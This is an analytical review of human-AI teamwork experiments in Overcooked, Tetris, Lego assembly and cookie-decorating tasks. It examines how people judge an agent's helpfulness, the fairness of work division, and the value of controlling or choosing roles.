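Mayer and colleagues also asked people to rate eight statements, including "I contributed more to the team's performance". Ratings of this statement did not clearly predict which agent people chose. The Bayes factor was 2.7 with few targets, where the estimated effect was slightly negative, and 1.6 with many. Other ratings predicted the choice much better. With few targets, the strongest predictors were whether the person and the bot were a team and whether they had a similar playing style. With many,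 the strongest predictor was whether the bot was fun to play with.

However, the statement is a poor measure of feeling useful. It is about whether the person contributed *more*, presumably more than the agent, and a person can do less than half the work and still feel that their part mattered. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) proposes a questionnaire with a separate part for the person's own investment in the cooperation and the support they gave. That is a closer measure, although a person can put in effort without being useful.

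The experiment gives strong evidence that people dislike a partner that ignores what they are trying to do. The evidence that they dislike being outscored is weaker and may depend on the scoreboard. People may also want to contribute for its own sake, but their preference for Omit over Delay is evidence against this being the main explanation.

### Relying on each other in the kitchen

In the target game, each player can earn points alone, so a person's points are a natural measure of what they did. In Overcooked, the points belong to the team, and it can take both players to make one soup. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the two players use each other's work with a metric called constructive interdependence, which counts useful handovers.

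Biswas and colleagues begin by describing each action in terms of what must be true before it and what it makes true, using a notation from automated planning called STRIPS. Putting an onion on a counter makes it true that an onion is there, and picking it up requires that to be true already. If one player puts the onion there and the other picks it up, the first player's action has made the second player's action possible. They call the first player the giver, the second the receiver, and the pair of actions an interdependence.

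An interdependence is constructive if the object that one teammate gives another ends up in something the team is trying to produce, such as a finished soup, and if the giver doesn't later get it back in the same state and the receiver hasn't held it in that state before.

Consider a kitchen where a person and an agent can both reach everything, and where the team makes one soup for 20 points. They could do it in several ways:

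- The agent fetches three onions, cooks them, fetches a dish and serves the soup, while the person stands aside. The team gets 20 points with no interdependence at all.
- The person puts three onions on the counter, one after another. The agent picks up each one, puts it in the pot and later serves the soup. The team gets 20 points with three constructive interdependencies.
- The person puts an onion on the counter, and the agent picks it up and puts it back. The person takes it away again. The players have exchanged the onion twice, but it has gone in a circle, so neither exchange is constructive.
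- The person puts an onion on the counter, and the agent walks past it to fetch its own. Biswas and colleagues count this as an opening that the agent did not accept.

The team's score can't distinguish between the first two, although they would feel very different to the person.

### What high-scoring agents do with an offered onion

Biswas and colleagues tested four agents, called COLE, MEP, FCP and HSP. FCP comes from Strouse and colleagues' method and HSP from Yu and colleagues'. All four had trained with a varied set of partners and were rewarded mainly for the team's score. The researchers recruited 36 students, five of them for a pilot study, to play with the agents in two kitchens. In Forced Coordination neither player can make a soup alone. In Counter Circuit either player can do everything, but passing onions across the long middle counter saves a lot of walking. The table gives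 the averages for teams of one person and one agent.

| Agent | Counter Circuit: score | Useful handovers | Openings ignored | Forced Coordination: score | Useful handovers | Openings ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.1 | 41% |
| FCP | 22.6 | 1.0 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.1 | 37% |

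COLE's teams scored higher in Counter Circuit than in Forced Coordination but made about a sixth as many useful handovers. At 20 points a soup, they served nearly four soups in Counter Circuit and made about one useful handover for every two soups. When people put down an item that COLE could have used, COLE left it there 70% of the time, and the other agents left such items even more often.

Across all the games, the correlation between the team's score and the number of useful handovers was 0.81 in Forced Coordination and 0.19 in Counter Circuit. Biswas and colleagues conclude that the score is a reliable sign of cooperation only where the task requires cooperation. They are right about Counter Circuit, but the high correlation in Forced Coordination follows almost entirely from the layout. Every soup there takes four handovers, because three onions and a dish must cross the counter, so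 counting handovers is close to counting soups. COLE's teams averaged 2.84 soups, and four times that is 11.4, the number of useful handovers in the table. The same calculation is accurate to within 2% for the other three agents.

A test with a scripted partner shows more clearly what happens when an agent doesn't expect a person's help. In Counter Circuit, Biswas and colleagues programmed one cook to do nothing but put onions on the counter for the agent to cook and serve. MEP ignored 76% of the openings this gave it, and COLE ignored 89%. HSP and FCP ignored all of them, and their teams served no soup. A person who chose that job, a sensible one in that kitchen, would have added nothing to the score when playing with HSP or FCP.

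This doesn't mean that the agents deliberately refuse help. Biswas and colleagues point to a known training problem in which agents that learn together on a task with several workable strategies tend to settle on working separately before they have explored the strategies that need both of them. The measure also has a limitation. People sometimes put an onion on a counter just to free their hands, and the measure counts that as an offer too. This could inflate the figures for people, but hardly those for the scripted cook, which put things down only to offer them.

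Biswas and colleagues also added a bonus for constructive interdependence to the training reward. Agents trained with three of the methods made more useful handovers, while their scores stayed about the same. These results come from training runs without people, and the researchers describe them as preliminary.

### Handovers and usefulness

People probably feel superfluous when an agent ignores their onions, but the study can't confirm this. The extended version of *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) lists the six statements that participants rated after each round. They cover whether the partner contributed, whether each side tried to work with the other, and whether each responded. None covers whether the person felt useful or would choose the agent again.

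Constructive interdependence also differs from contribution, which can be measured by comparing the team's score with what it would have been if the person had done nothing. Suppose an agent can serve 5 soups alone. If the person passes it 15 onions that it could have fetched just as quickly, the team still serves 5 soups, so there are 15 constructive interdependencies but the person's contribution is zero. If the person instead works at a separate pot and serves one soup without help, the team serves 6, so the person has contributed one soup without any interdependence.

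Someone who wants to be part of a team may enjoy passing onions even if it saves no time, while someone who wants to make a difference may prefer cooking in the separate pot. The target game gives some support to both possibilities, since people liked partners that felt like teammates but were also happy with ones that kept out of their way. An agent that maximises handovers could easily annoy someone who would rather make their own soup.

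### More deliveries, same score

In McDonald and Gonzalez's Overcooked study, people delivered a growing share of the dishes while the team's score stayed level. Nobody told them to deliver more, and it didn't help the team, so this may seem like direct evidence that people want to be useful. McDonald and Gonzalez write that people "appear to be more inclined to complete the dish delivery" than to put onions in the pot.

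But the agent didn't change over the 20 episodes, so the score it would have reached with an idle partner didn't change either. The score it reached with the person also stayed the same. On average, then, people's contribution didn't grow, at least as measured by the difference they made to the score. They took over a more visible job that the agent would otherwise have done. This may have made them *feel* more useful, which could be what they wanted, but McDonald and Gonzalez don't report a measure of that feeling alongside the deliveries.

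Practice could produce the same trend even if people had no such wish. A beginner is slow with the controls, so the agent often takes the soup first. After ten episodes, the same person gets to the pot sooner, and the agent, which reacts to whatever is left to do, goes back to fetching onions. McDonald and Gonzalez think that people probably went on learning, even though the score didn't show it. Pairs of people, who had no capable agent to rely on, improved steadily over the same number of episodes.

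Participants may not have known that they were working with a machine. Before the game, the experimenters put them in a simulated waiting room for 5 to 25 seconds, as if they were waiting for another player, and asked them afterwards whether they thought their partner was a human or an AI. Those who believed it was a human might have delivered more dishes out of politeness, to avoid leaving a stranger with all the work. This social motive would differ from wanting an AI partner to leave them something to contribute.

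An experimenter could rule out the bonus per dish as a motive by paying everyone a flat fee. The experimenter could also test whether people deliver just because they enjoy it by truthfully telling half the participants that the agent will deliver every dish just as quickly without their help. People who enjoy delivering should carry on, while people who want to make a difference should look for something else to do.

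## What counts as a fair division of work between a person and a machine?

People in the target game tended to choose agents whose scores were close to their own, but equal scores are only one standard of fairness. Two teammates can do the same number of jobs while one does all the hard ones, or work the same hours while one does only jobs they hate. Researchers have turned several standards into formulas a robot can calculate, and the formulas often give different divisions of the same work.

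### Five standards

- **Equal number.** Every teammate does the same number of tasks. Habibian and Losey (2022), in *Encouraging Human Interaction with Robot Teams*, score teammate i's share as fᵢ = −| T/N − Tᵢ |, where T is the number of tasks, N the number of teammates and Tᵢ the number of tasks that teammate i does. An exactly equal share scores 0, and each task too many or too few lowers the score by 1.
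- **Equal effort.** Every teammate works equally hard. Habibian and Losey measure effort by distance, so fᵢ = −| D/N − Dᵢ |, where D is how far the whole team travels and Dᵢ is how far teammate i travels. Time or energy could replace distance.
- **Division by ability.** Chang, Trafton and colleagues (2021), in *Unfair! Perceptions of Fairness in Human-Robot Teams*, ask whether two people get an equal chance to do what they are best at. Their measure is C₁/S₁ − C₂/S₂, where S₁ is the number of available tasks that are person 1's speciality and C₁ is how many of those person 1 does.
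- **Division by preference.** Chang, Baraka and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams*, give each person a number from 0 to 1 for how much they like each type of task. If two people do equally many tasks, the measure is the average liking for person 1's tasks minus the average for person 2's.
- **Equal time from the robot.** The 2021 paper also proposes (t₁ − t₂)/(t₁ + t₂), where t₁ is the time that the robot spends on the same type of task as person 1. This standard needs at least two people, and it shares out the robot's help or company rather than the work.

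The last three measures are 0 when the two people are in balance and move towards 1 or −1 as one of them gets more than the other.

Division by ability can mean giving each job to whoever does it best, or giving the more able teammate a larger share. These rules give the same division when teammates have different specialities, but when both teammates are strongest at the same job, one of them has to do something else.

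### Six jobs in a kitchen

Suppose a person and a robot have to clean a kitchen. Scrubbing a burnt pot takes 6 minutes, sweeping the floor takes 2, and drying each of four plates takes 1. The six jobs add up to 12 minutes of work. Suppose also, for now, that the person and the robot are equally fast.

Suppose a person and a machine have six jobs to divide. Scrubbing a pot takes 6 minutes, and the other five jobs take 6 minutes in total. If each does three jobs, whoever scrubs the pot works for at least 8 minutes and the other works for at most 4. If they split the effort equally, at 6 minutes each, one must scrub the pot and the other must do the remaining five jobs, so no division equalizes both the number of jobs and the effort.

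Suppose the robot can scrub the pot in 2 minutes. If it scrubs and sweeps while the person dries the plates, the kitchen is clean as soon as possible, and the split is equal in time because each works for 4 minutes. But the robot's jobs would have taken the person 8 minutes, so the robot did twice as much work if we measure by how hard the jobs are for a person. If the person enjoys scrubbing and hates drying plates, dividing the jobs by preference gives them the pot, and the cleaning takes 6 minutes instead of 4.

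### Three tennis balls

Habibian and Losey wanted robots to divide work in a way that would encourage a bystander to join in. Their robots plan the division of tasks and their own movements together, and choose the combination that maximises

f_H + P(the person's tasks | the robots' movements)

Here f_H is the fairness of the person's own share, measured by number of tasks or by effort. P is the probability that the person correctly infers their share from watching the robots move, so it measures legibility. Simply adding the two implies a strong choice of weights. P can't exceed 1, and one task too many lowers f_H by 1, so robots that count tasks will practically never accept an unequal share to make a plan clearer. If they measure distance instead, the balance between fairness and legibility depends on whether they use metres or centimetres.

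In the live experiment, 11 people from a university sat beside two robot arms at a table with three tennis balls. They had to work out from the arms' movements what to pick up, press a button to pause the arms, and then clear their share. In the first half, people preferred legible teams to teams that aimed only to finish quickly. They also identified their ball correctly more often with the legible teams, but they didn't identify it any sooner.

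The second half compared two pairs of teams. Both teams in each pair were legible, but only one was also fair. In the first pair, the fair team left the person the closest ball, and the other team left them the farthest. In the second, the fair team left the person one ball, and the other team left them two. People preferred the fair teams (p < 0.001).

However, the fair team always gave the person less work than the unfair team did, so anyone who simply wanted to do less would have chosen it too. The equal-number formula treats doing too little as being as unfair as doing too much. With three balls and three teammates, a person scores −1 for clearing either two balls or none. Habibian and Losey tested only unfair teams in which the person did too much. A robot team that cleared the whole table would have shown whether people wanted an equal share or just a smaller one. The study also had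 only eleven participants, although their preferences were consistent enough to be statistically significant.

Participants in two larger online studies, with 50 people each, could not spare themselves effort, because they only watched simulated teams and said which they would rather join. In the first study, people preferred legible teams to ones that were only efficient. In the second, they chose between teams that were only legible and teams that were also fair. They chose the fair team 77% of the time in a version of Overcooked, where fairness meant doing an equal number of tasks, but only 47% of the time in a game about reaching targets, where it meant travelling equally far. The second result is not significantly different from chance.

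These results don't establish that people care more about equal numbers than equal effort, because the two standards never appeared in the same game. Comparing the lengths of three moving dots' paths is also hard, while a cook with nothing to do is easy to spot, so people may care about effort and still fail to notice that it is unequal.

### Sharing turns at Tetris

In most of the other experiments, a machine divides work or help among people. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates* (Claure, Chen and colleagues, 2019) studied 282 people who played Tetris online in pairs. Both players worked on one board for a joint score. Each game had 30 turns, and an algorithm decided which player controlled the seven pieces in each turn.

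The algorithm belongs to a family called multi-armed bandits, after slot machines with unknown payouts. It doesn't know who plays better, so it has to learn this while trying to get a high score. It gives each player the estimate

average score per turn + 2√(ln T / n)

where T is the total number of turns, n is the number that this player has had so far, and scores are scaled to lie roughly between 0 and 1. The second term is a bonus for players it has seen little of, so that one bad turn doesn't count too heavily against them. An ordinary bandit algorithm picks the player with the higher estimate every time, and the weaker player eventually gets hardly any turns.

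Claure and colleagues add a guaranteed minimum share of turns for each player. With a minimum of 25%, each player gets one turn in every block of four, and the other two go to whoever has the higher estimate. With 33%, each player gets one turn in every block of three, and the player with the higher estimate gets the third. With 50%, the players alternate.

In theory, a higher minimum share of turns should lower the team's score. If the stronger player earns 10 points more per turn, reserving 10 of the 30 turns for the weaker one loses the team 100 points compared with letting the stronger one play throughout. Claure and colleagues prove that their algorithm makes good use of the unreserved turns, but the proof doesn't count the points lost on the reserved ones. They expected the fairer versions to score lower, but found no significant difference. The median score was highest with equal turns.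 Weaker players seemed to score less per turn when they had the smallest guaranteed share, perhaps because they stopped trying. If so, an algorithm that treats each player's skill as fixed will underestimate how many points the team loses by leaving someone out.

The guarantee had a clearer effect on trust than on judgements of fairness. Weaker players trusted the 33% version significantly more than the 25% version, but their fairness ratings did not differ significantly between the three versions. With the 25% minimum, weaker players rated their own share less fair than stronger players rated theirs (3.97 against 4.82 on a seven-point scale). Some people thought the better player deserved more turns. One of them wrote that this "makes sense but was why it felt unfair".

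### One unfairness colours another

People don't separate the standards when they judge a team. In the 2021 experiment by Chang and colleagues, 95 people watched one-minute animations of a robot and two workers, Chris and Pat, preparing a restaurant. Chris was best at moving boxes and Pat at cutting flowers. All three did six jobs in every version. In some versions Chris and Pat could use their strengths equally, while in others the robot took so many boxes that Chris moved only half of them and Pat cut all the flowers. The robot also either split its time equally between Chris's and Pat's types of job or spent it all on Chris's.

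Viewers were asked only whether the robot had been fair in letting people do what they were best at. They rated it 1.47 points lower out of 7 when these opportunities were unbalanced, but they also rated it 1.44 points lower when the robot divided its time unevenly, although the question was not about time. A robot that fully meets one standard of fairness may therefore still be rated poorly on it because it neglects another.

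It's also unclear whom the viewers thought the robot had wronged when it took Chris's boxes. Chang and colleagues count this as unfair to Pat, who did more of the work that suited Pat. Yet they base the measure on the idea that people like doing what they are good at, which would make Chris the victim. One viewer wrote that the robot had "robbed Chris" of the chance to do such work. Taking the boxes made no significant difference to viewers' separate ratings of how the robot had treated Chris and Pat.

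### A fairer robot, fewer cookies

Chang, Baraka and colleagues tried to build an algorithm that people would consider fair, and revised it after a first test. Participants decorated virtual cookies in rounds of up to 30 seconds. In each round, a simulated robot gave the participant and another worker each either letter cookies, which were quick to make, or square cookies, which were slow. Participants thought the other worker was a person they had just met, but it was a program whose skills and tastes the researchers had chosen.

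The first algorithm was meant to equalise both ability and preference. It measured ability by each worker's average skill at the tasks they received, then averaged the ability gap with the preference gap and aimed for 0. But the two gaps could cancel out, so a division could count as perfectly fair when one worker got all the work they were good at and the other got all the work they liked. Also, because both workers were usually best at letters, equalising skill meant keeping the better worker away from them.

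Six people who tried the system rated its overall fairness at 3.33 out of 7, compared with 2.67 for an algorithm that only maximised output. Simulations had predicted a rating of 7. The more able participants wanted to do more of what they were good at.

The revised algorithm draws on the psychologist J. Stacy Adams's theory of equity, in which a division is fair when people get outcomes in proportion to what they put in. The outcome here is how much a worker likes the tasks they do, added up over all of them, and the input is the worker's total ability:

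inequity = (liking₁ / ability₁) − (liking₂ / ability₂)

If one worker has a total ability of 1.1 and the other 0.9, the division is fair when their liking for their work adds up to 5.5 and 4.5, because both ratios of liking to ability are 5. The formula entitles the abler worker to more enjoyable work, but it is based on ability rather than work done, so an able worker who slacked off would keep the same claim. The robot's reward gives output a weight of 0.7 and equity 0.3.

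Seven people compared the revised robot with the output-maximising one. They were faster at letters but much preferred squares. The output-maximising robot gave them letters in all eight rounds, while the revised robot gave them squares in 3.57 rounds on average.

| | Cookies per team | Overall fairness | Fairness about preferences | Fairness about ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test: output only | 24.55 | 2.67 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
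| First test: equal ability and preference | 19.23 | 3.33 | 4.17 | 3.67 |
| Second test: output only | 16.30 | 4.86 | 3.71 | 5.57 |
| Second test: output and equity | 14.45 | 5.00 | 5.14 | 5.14 |

Teams produced less with the fairer robot, by about 22% in the first test and 11% in the second. Chang and colleagues suggest that the revised robot can stay efficient, because three of the seven teams did about equally well with both robots, but the average still fell. The real loss may be larger, because in the published procedure participants worked with the output-maximising robot first and so had more practice by the time they worked with the fairer one.

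The clearest gain is in fairness about preferences, which rose from 3.71 to 5.14. But before the second test, the researchers told participants that one robot considered only speed and the other also considered preferences, so participants may have been repeating what they had heard. The overall rating of the output-maximising robot also rose by more than two points between the tests, although its objective hadn't changed. The new explanation, or the different mix of skills and tastes, apparently mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Of the four people asked which robot they would work with again, two chose each robot. The experiment had few participants and no statistical tests, so it is more useful for finding faults in the formulas than for choosing between them.

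### Players and spectators

Chang and colleagues think the first algorithm failed partly because players judge fairness differently from spectators. The restaurant viewers in 2021 had approved of balanced ability, but the more skilled cookie decorators disliked it. This explanation is possible, but the measure had also changed. In the restaurant, Chris and Pat had different specialities, so both could do what they did best. In the bakery, balancing ability meant holding the better worker back, and a spectator might well have disliked that too.

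The tennis-ball experiments have the same limitation. Players preferred teams that equalised effort and spectators did not, but the players reached across a real table while the spectators watched shapes on a screen, so taking part may not explain the difference. Researchers could test whether taking part matters by showing spectators a recording of a real game and comparing their ratings with the players'.

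### How judgements change during the work

Nearly all of these ratings were collected at the end of a task. *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction* (Claure, Candon and colleagues, 2024) examined how people judged fairness during one. Forty people played two-minute rounds of Space Invaders against a robot called Shutter, while a second robot, Nao, shot down aliens for one side or the other. Nao helped both sides equally in the first round. In each of the next two rounds, it helped only one side for either the first or the second minute and helped both equally for the other minute. The extra help went to the participant in half the cases and to Shutter in the rest.

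After each round, participants watched a recording and rated how fair Nao's support had been up to each of three points in it, then rated the round as a whole. These are the averages on a five-point scale for the two unequal rounds.

| Unequal help | After 5 seconds | After 60 seconds | After 119 seconds | Whole round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the first minute | 2.88 | 1.92 | 2.22 | 1.60 |
| In the second minute | 2.82 | 3.28 | 1.82 | 1.63 |

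Ratings fell once the help became unequal. They rose slightly, but not significantly, when Nao went back to sharing equally. Nao never made up for the earlier minute, so the side it had neglected was still worse off at the end, and the ratings may reflect that rather than a grudge. A round in which Nao compensated that side would show whether people forgive an imbalance once the robot has corrected it.

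People rated the fairness of the whole round about equally low whether the unfairness came early or late, and lower than they had rated it at any of the three points during the task. They rated the equal round 3.48. A fair finish therefore may not repair an agent's reputation, and averaging the ratings made during the task would overestimate how fair people think it was overall. The equal round always came first, though, so its higher rating may be partly due to the order.

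Self-interest doesn't fully explain the ratings. People who received the extra help did not rate Nao as significantly fairer than those who lost out, either during the round or afterwards, though their overall ratings were higher (p = 0.07). But the players were competing for help and for a dollar per win. People cooperating in a kitchen may be more patient with a minute of unequal work if it gets the soup served.

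The safest approach for an engineer is probably to keep the division reasonably fair throughout. The Tetris algorithm already does this by keeping each player close to their guaranteed share at every stage of the game.

### Why share equally with a machine that doesn't tire?

When two flatmates share the chores equally, each gives up part of an evening. A robot doesn't get tired or bored, and it has nothing it would rather do. If it gives up nothing by working, there seems to be no particular reason to consider an equal split fair, and perhaps the robot should do everything the person doesn't want to do.

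This objection doesn't apply when a machine divides work among several people, because people do get tired. Chang and colleagues (2021) argue that people in such teams will compare themselves mainly with each other, because their abilities are more alike. In the Tetris and cookie experiments, the machine divided work among people, so the results can't show how much of the work the machine itself should do.

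In the most relevant study, *Defining Fairness in Human-Robot Teams* (Chang, Pope and colleagues, 2020), thirty people sorted objects with a robot that was good at the required arithmetic but slow at moving things. People's fairness ratings were 27% higher when the robot also moved objects as fast as it could than when it concentrated on the arithmetic. Some participants thought that everyone should do what they were best at, while others thought that everyone should do some of each type of job. By the second standard, giving a machine only the easy part is unfair, even if the machine wouldn't find the hard part unpleasant.

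Chang and colleagues conclude that apparent exertion matters more than how the work is actually divided. But a robot that moves objects also leaves fewer for the person to move, so people may have welcomed the help. Or they may have seen its effort as a sign of commitment. In *Effort and performance in a cooperative activity*, participants kept going longer and collected more coins when they thought their partner had worked hard. A machine that visibly struggles might have a similar effect on people who know it feels nothing, but that result doesn't establish this.

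People seem willing to call an AI partner fair. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), participants played a public-goods game, in which each member of a group decides how much to contribute to a shared fund. Their ratings of their teammates' fairness did not differ significantly when one teammate was labeled as an AI, though they saw the AI more as a tool than as a teammate. These ratings don't show that people think a machine deserves an equal share of the work.

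An equal split can also make sense even if people owe the machine nothing. When teammates work at the same time, the job is finished only when the last one is done, so it is often quickest to keep both busy for the same amount of time. That is why 4 minutes each was the best division in the kitchen. But dividing work for efficiency would give most of the tasks to a robot that was fast at everything.

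A person may also want a share of the work for their own sake, so that they are neither overworked nor idle. Habibian and Losey's formula for people who take part counts only the person's share and ignores how evenly the robots divide the rest. This avoids the question of what a robot deserves, but it doesn't explain why the person's ideal share should be exactly one third.

So the objection is largely unanswered for one person working with one machine. The tennis-ball table would be a good place to test it. Researchers could let people choose between clearing one ball and clearing none, and ask separately which division is fairer. People who think the robots should do the work would say that clearing none is fair. Some might still choose to clear one because they would rather help than watch.

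## Do people want to choose their own role or direct the AI?

A division of work can be perfectly fair even if the person had no say in it. There are three kinds of say that a person might want:

- **Choosing one's own task**, such as deciding to deliver the soups and letting the partner do whatever it likes.
- **Directing the partner**, such as telling it to fetch onions.
- **Leading the team**, which means deciding who does what for everybody.

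With only two players, choosing a role and directing the AI are hard to tell apart, since a player who tells the agent to stick to onions has more or less chosen to do the deliveries. But directing a team takes much more effort than picking a job, because it means keeping track of everyone's work.

### An agent with settings

To find out whether people like directing a partner, McDonald and Gonzalez needed an agent that would take directions. They trained one with a method they call Behavior Shaping. (It is the agent with varied training rewards that outscored an ordinary self-play agent in four kitchens out of five.) The method works like this:

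1. The engineers choose some behaviours that people can easily understand. In Overcooked these were delivering a dish, plating a soup and putting an onion in the pot.
2. Before each practice game, the program draws a random weight for each behaviour, usually between −2 and 2. Each cook gets its own weights.
3. During the game, the agent earns the usual shared point for every dish that the team delivers. It also earns the relevant weight each time it performs one of the behaviours itself.
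4. The agent sees its own weights along with the state of the kitchen. Over 500 million steps of practice, it learns to play differently depending on what the weights are.
5. After training, a person can set the weights by hand. A weight of 1 appears on the screen as "Encourage", 0 as "Neutral" and −1 as "Discourage".

The agent's reward at each step is therefore

r′ = R + ω₁ × (deliveries) + ω₂ × (onions added) + ω₃ × (soups plated)

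where R is the shared reward, each ω is a weight, and the agent counts only its own actions. Suppose a person encourages onions and discourages plating and delivering. If the agent fills the pot and the person serves the soup, the agent earns 3 for the onions and 1 for the dish. If the agent also plates and delivers the soup, it loses 2 of those 4 points. It does better by leaving the soup to the person.

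A setting that discourages an action doesn't forbid it. If the person never collects the soup, the agent can lose a net 1 point by serving it, then gain 3 for refilling the pot. The agent can therefore get a higher reward by departing from the settings on the screen.

### What control was worth

In their second experiment, McDonald and Gonzalez gave these settings to 116 people, who earned a bonus for each dish delivered. Everyone played with three versions of the same agent. They chose the controllable version's settings before each round, using one control for onions and another for plating and delivering together. They could see but not change the fixed version's settings, and could neither see nor change the hidden version's. The program picked the fixed and hidden settings at random, but never discouraged both behaviours at once.

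Each person played three rounds per version in each of two kitchens. After every round they rated the partner on a sliding scale, which the researchers divided into 21 steps. The table gives the estimated effects on those ratings, in steps. The first two rows are comparisons with hidden settings, and the statistical model controls for the score, the kitchen and the settings themselves.

| | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
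|---|---|---|---|
| Settings shown but fixed | 1.76 | 0.39 (not significant) | 0.18 (not significant) |
| Settings chosen by the person | 2.09 | 1.55 | 1.39 |
| Each extra point of score | 0.90 | 1.25 | 1.23 |

One point of score is almost certainly one dish, because McDonald and Gonzalez define the score in their first experiment as the number of dishes delivered, and they mention centring the survey answers but not rescaling the score. If so, control raised perceived effectiveness as much as 1.24 extra dishes per round would have (1.55/1.25), and enjoyment as much as 1.13 extra dishes (1.39/1.23). Given the uncertainty in the estimated effect of control, the equivalent could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.6 dishes.

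Part of the controllable version's advantage over the hidden one could come from seeing the settings rather than choosing them. The fixed version also shows the settings, and compared with it, control is worth 0.93 dishes per round for effectiveness and 0.98 for enjoyment, or about one dish.

The exchange rate only compares two influences on a slider. It doesn't show that people would give up a dish to have control, because nobody offered them that trade. Their choice before the last round in each kitchen, when they could pick any of the three partners, is closer to a real test. McDonald and Gonzalez's model predicts that most people would pick the controllable partner in every kitchen, even after allowing for the scores they had achieved with each partner. But people earned money per dish, so some may have picked the controllable partner because they had worked out better settings and expected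 to earn more.

It's also unclear whether people liked choosing the settings or just liked the settings they chose. Someone who enjoys delivering can get a partner that leaves the deliveries to them if they control the settings, but only by luck if they don't. The model accounts for some settings being more popular on average, but not for different people preferring different settings. A fairer comparison would give people a fixed partner with the settings they had picked in an earlier round. If they still rated the controllable partner higher, the choosing itself would matter.

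Controls can also backfire. People rated a partner higher when they thought it had followed its settings, especially when they had chosen the settings themselves. The estimated advantage of choosing the settings disappears when a person rates the partner's obedience about five steps below average. A control that only half works may therefore do little to improve people's ratings.

### Did they choose settings to make the agent predictable?

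McDonald and Gonzalez expected people to use the controls to make the agent more predictable. They reasoned that an agent with one behaviour encouraged and the other discouraged mostly does one thing, so its partner can easily guess what it will do next. In three of the five kitchens, people favoured such settings in the final round, even though other settings scored as well or better on average. In Counter Circuit, people were split between encouraging only onions and encouraging everything, neither of which gave the best score. In Forced Coordination, the great majority encouraged everything, which makes sense because only the agent can reach the pot and the serving counter there.

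McDonald and Gonzalez take this as some indication that people value predictability over the score, but the ratings don't support that reading very well. In a comparison that accounts for how closely partners followed their settings, people rated the controllable partner only 0.01 steps more predictable than the fixed one, whose settings the program had picked at random. If people were choosing settings to make the partner more predictable, their choices apparently made almost no difference. Showing people the settings was enough to make the agent seem more predictable.

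The same settings would also suit someone who wants to specialise. If the agent adds onions and leaves the soups alone, its human partner serves them. That person has chosen their own role by directing the agent, perhaps because serving is more fun, more visible or less confusing than sharing every job. Or they may have believed that specialising is efficient. They could hardly know the average score for each combination of settings after three rounds with the controllable partner.

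The experiment could help separate these explanations, because the fixed partners had random settings. If people rated fixed partners with one job as more predictable than fixed partners with two, McDonald and Gonzalez's premise would at least be right. They included the settings in their model, but their table of results doesn't list those estimates. It would also help to know which job people kept for themselves. Someone who only wants a predictable partner should be as happy with an agent that only delivers as with one that only adds onions, but someone who wants to deliver should prefer the agent that only adds onions.

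### Letting the robot do the planning

The best evidence that people sometimes don't want control comes from a study in a mock factory. In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2015), 24 people assembled a Lego model with a mobile robot and a human assistant. They had to fetch and build eight kits of parts. The robot could only fetch, and it took two minutes per kit, slower than most people.

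Each participant worked under three arrangements. In one, they assigned every job and wrote the list on paper. In another, they picked only their own jobs, and the robot divided the rest between itself and the assistant. In the third, the robot assigned everything using a scheduling algorithm called Tercio. Tercio also decided the order of the jobs under all three arrangements. These are the average times in seconds.

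| Who assigned the jobs | Planning | Assembly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person | 315 | 582 | 897 |
| The person chose their own, the robot did the rest | 108 | 564 | 672 |
| The robot | 30 | 520 | 550 |

Gombolay and colleagues found that people were most willing to work with the robot again if it assigned everything (p < 0.001 against each alternative). People also preferred choosing only their own jobs to assigning everyone's (p = 0.001). The researchers had expected people to like choosing only their own jobs best and having no control least.

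Their comments suggest why. One participant called planning for three agents "a headache" and thought the robot was much better at it. Participants had been told to plan and finish quickly, but the researchers never told them their times, so they were judging efficiency by how the work felt. Several participants disagreed. One preferred picking their own jobs because some were more fun, even if the work took slightly longer. Another wrote that there is "something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers." Some suggested the robot should assign the jobs and let people override it when they were bored or overwhelmed.

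People in this experiment had to do the planning themselves if they wanted control. To choose well, they had to compare how long each worker needed for each of 16 pieces of work, while allowing for shared workstations and a ten-minute limit on finishing a kit. The results show that most people would rather not do this planning when a machine does it better, but not that they are indifferent to which job they get or would turn down a choice that required no effort.

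In a follow-up, Gombolay and colleagues replaced the robot with a human co-leader who was limited to fetching at the robot's speed. The co-leader pretended to write the schedules, but Tercio produced them. People's willingness to work with the human co-leader again did not differ significantly between the three arrangements. If people had only wanted a good schedule without the effort of making one, they should have wanted to cede control to the human too. Perhaps planning let a slow robot prove useful, while people already saw the human co-leader as valuable. More authority did raise people's opinion of the robot more than it raised their opinion of the human.

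People working with the robot also took on more work when they had a say. They gave themselves 11% more than the robot's own schedules did when they assigned everything, and 12% more when they chose only their own jobs. With a human co-leader, people who chose only their own jobs took on about 11% less than the algorithm would have given them. The researchers suggest that people underestimate how long their own work will take, and do so more when the teammate is a robot. The slow fetching can't explain the difference, because the human fetched just as slowly. But some people may have wanted to do more themselves, or may not have trusted the robot to do the work.

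### Getting the job one likes

People can get the job they prefer without assigning it themselves. In *Computational design of mixed-initiative human–robot teaming that considers human factors* (Gombolay, Bair and colleagues, 2017), a robot asked 18 people whether they preferred fetching or building, and 14 said building. It then drew up one schedule that followed each person's preference, one that ignored it and one that went against it. The researchers picked schedules that took about the same time overall, so people had no reason to prefer one for its speed.

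People were most willing to work again with a robot that followed their task preferences, and least willing with one that went against them (both p < 0.001 compared with a robot that ignored them). This suggests that people care which tasks they do even when someone else assigns them. However, few people would say no to the questions as worded, which asked whether they would work with the robot again "if the robot scheduled me to complete the tasks I preferred".

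Gombolay and colleagues nonetheless conclude that people will usually give up their preferred jobs if the team works better as a result. That fits the comments from the 2015 experiment, where many participants put efficiency first. An engineer could therefore give people much of the benefit of choice, without the planning, by asking what they like or inferring it from what they do.

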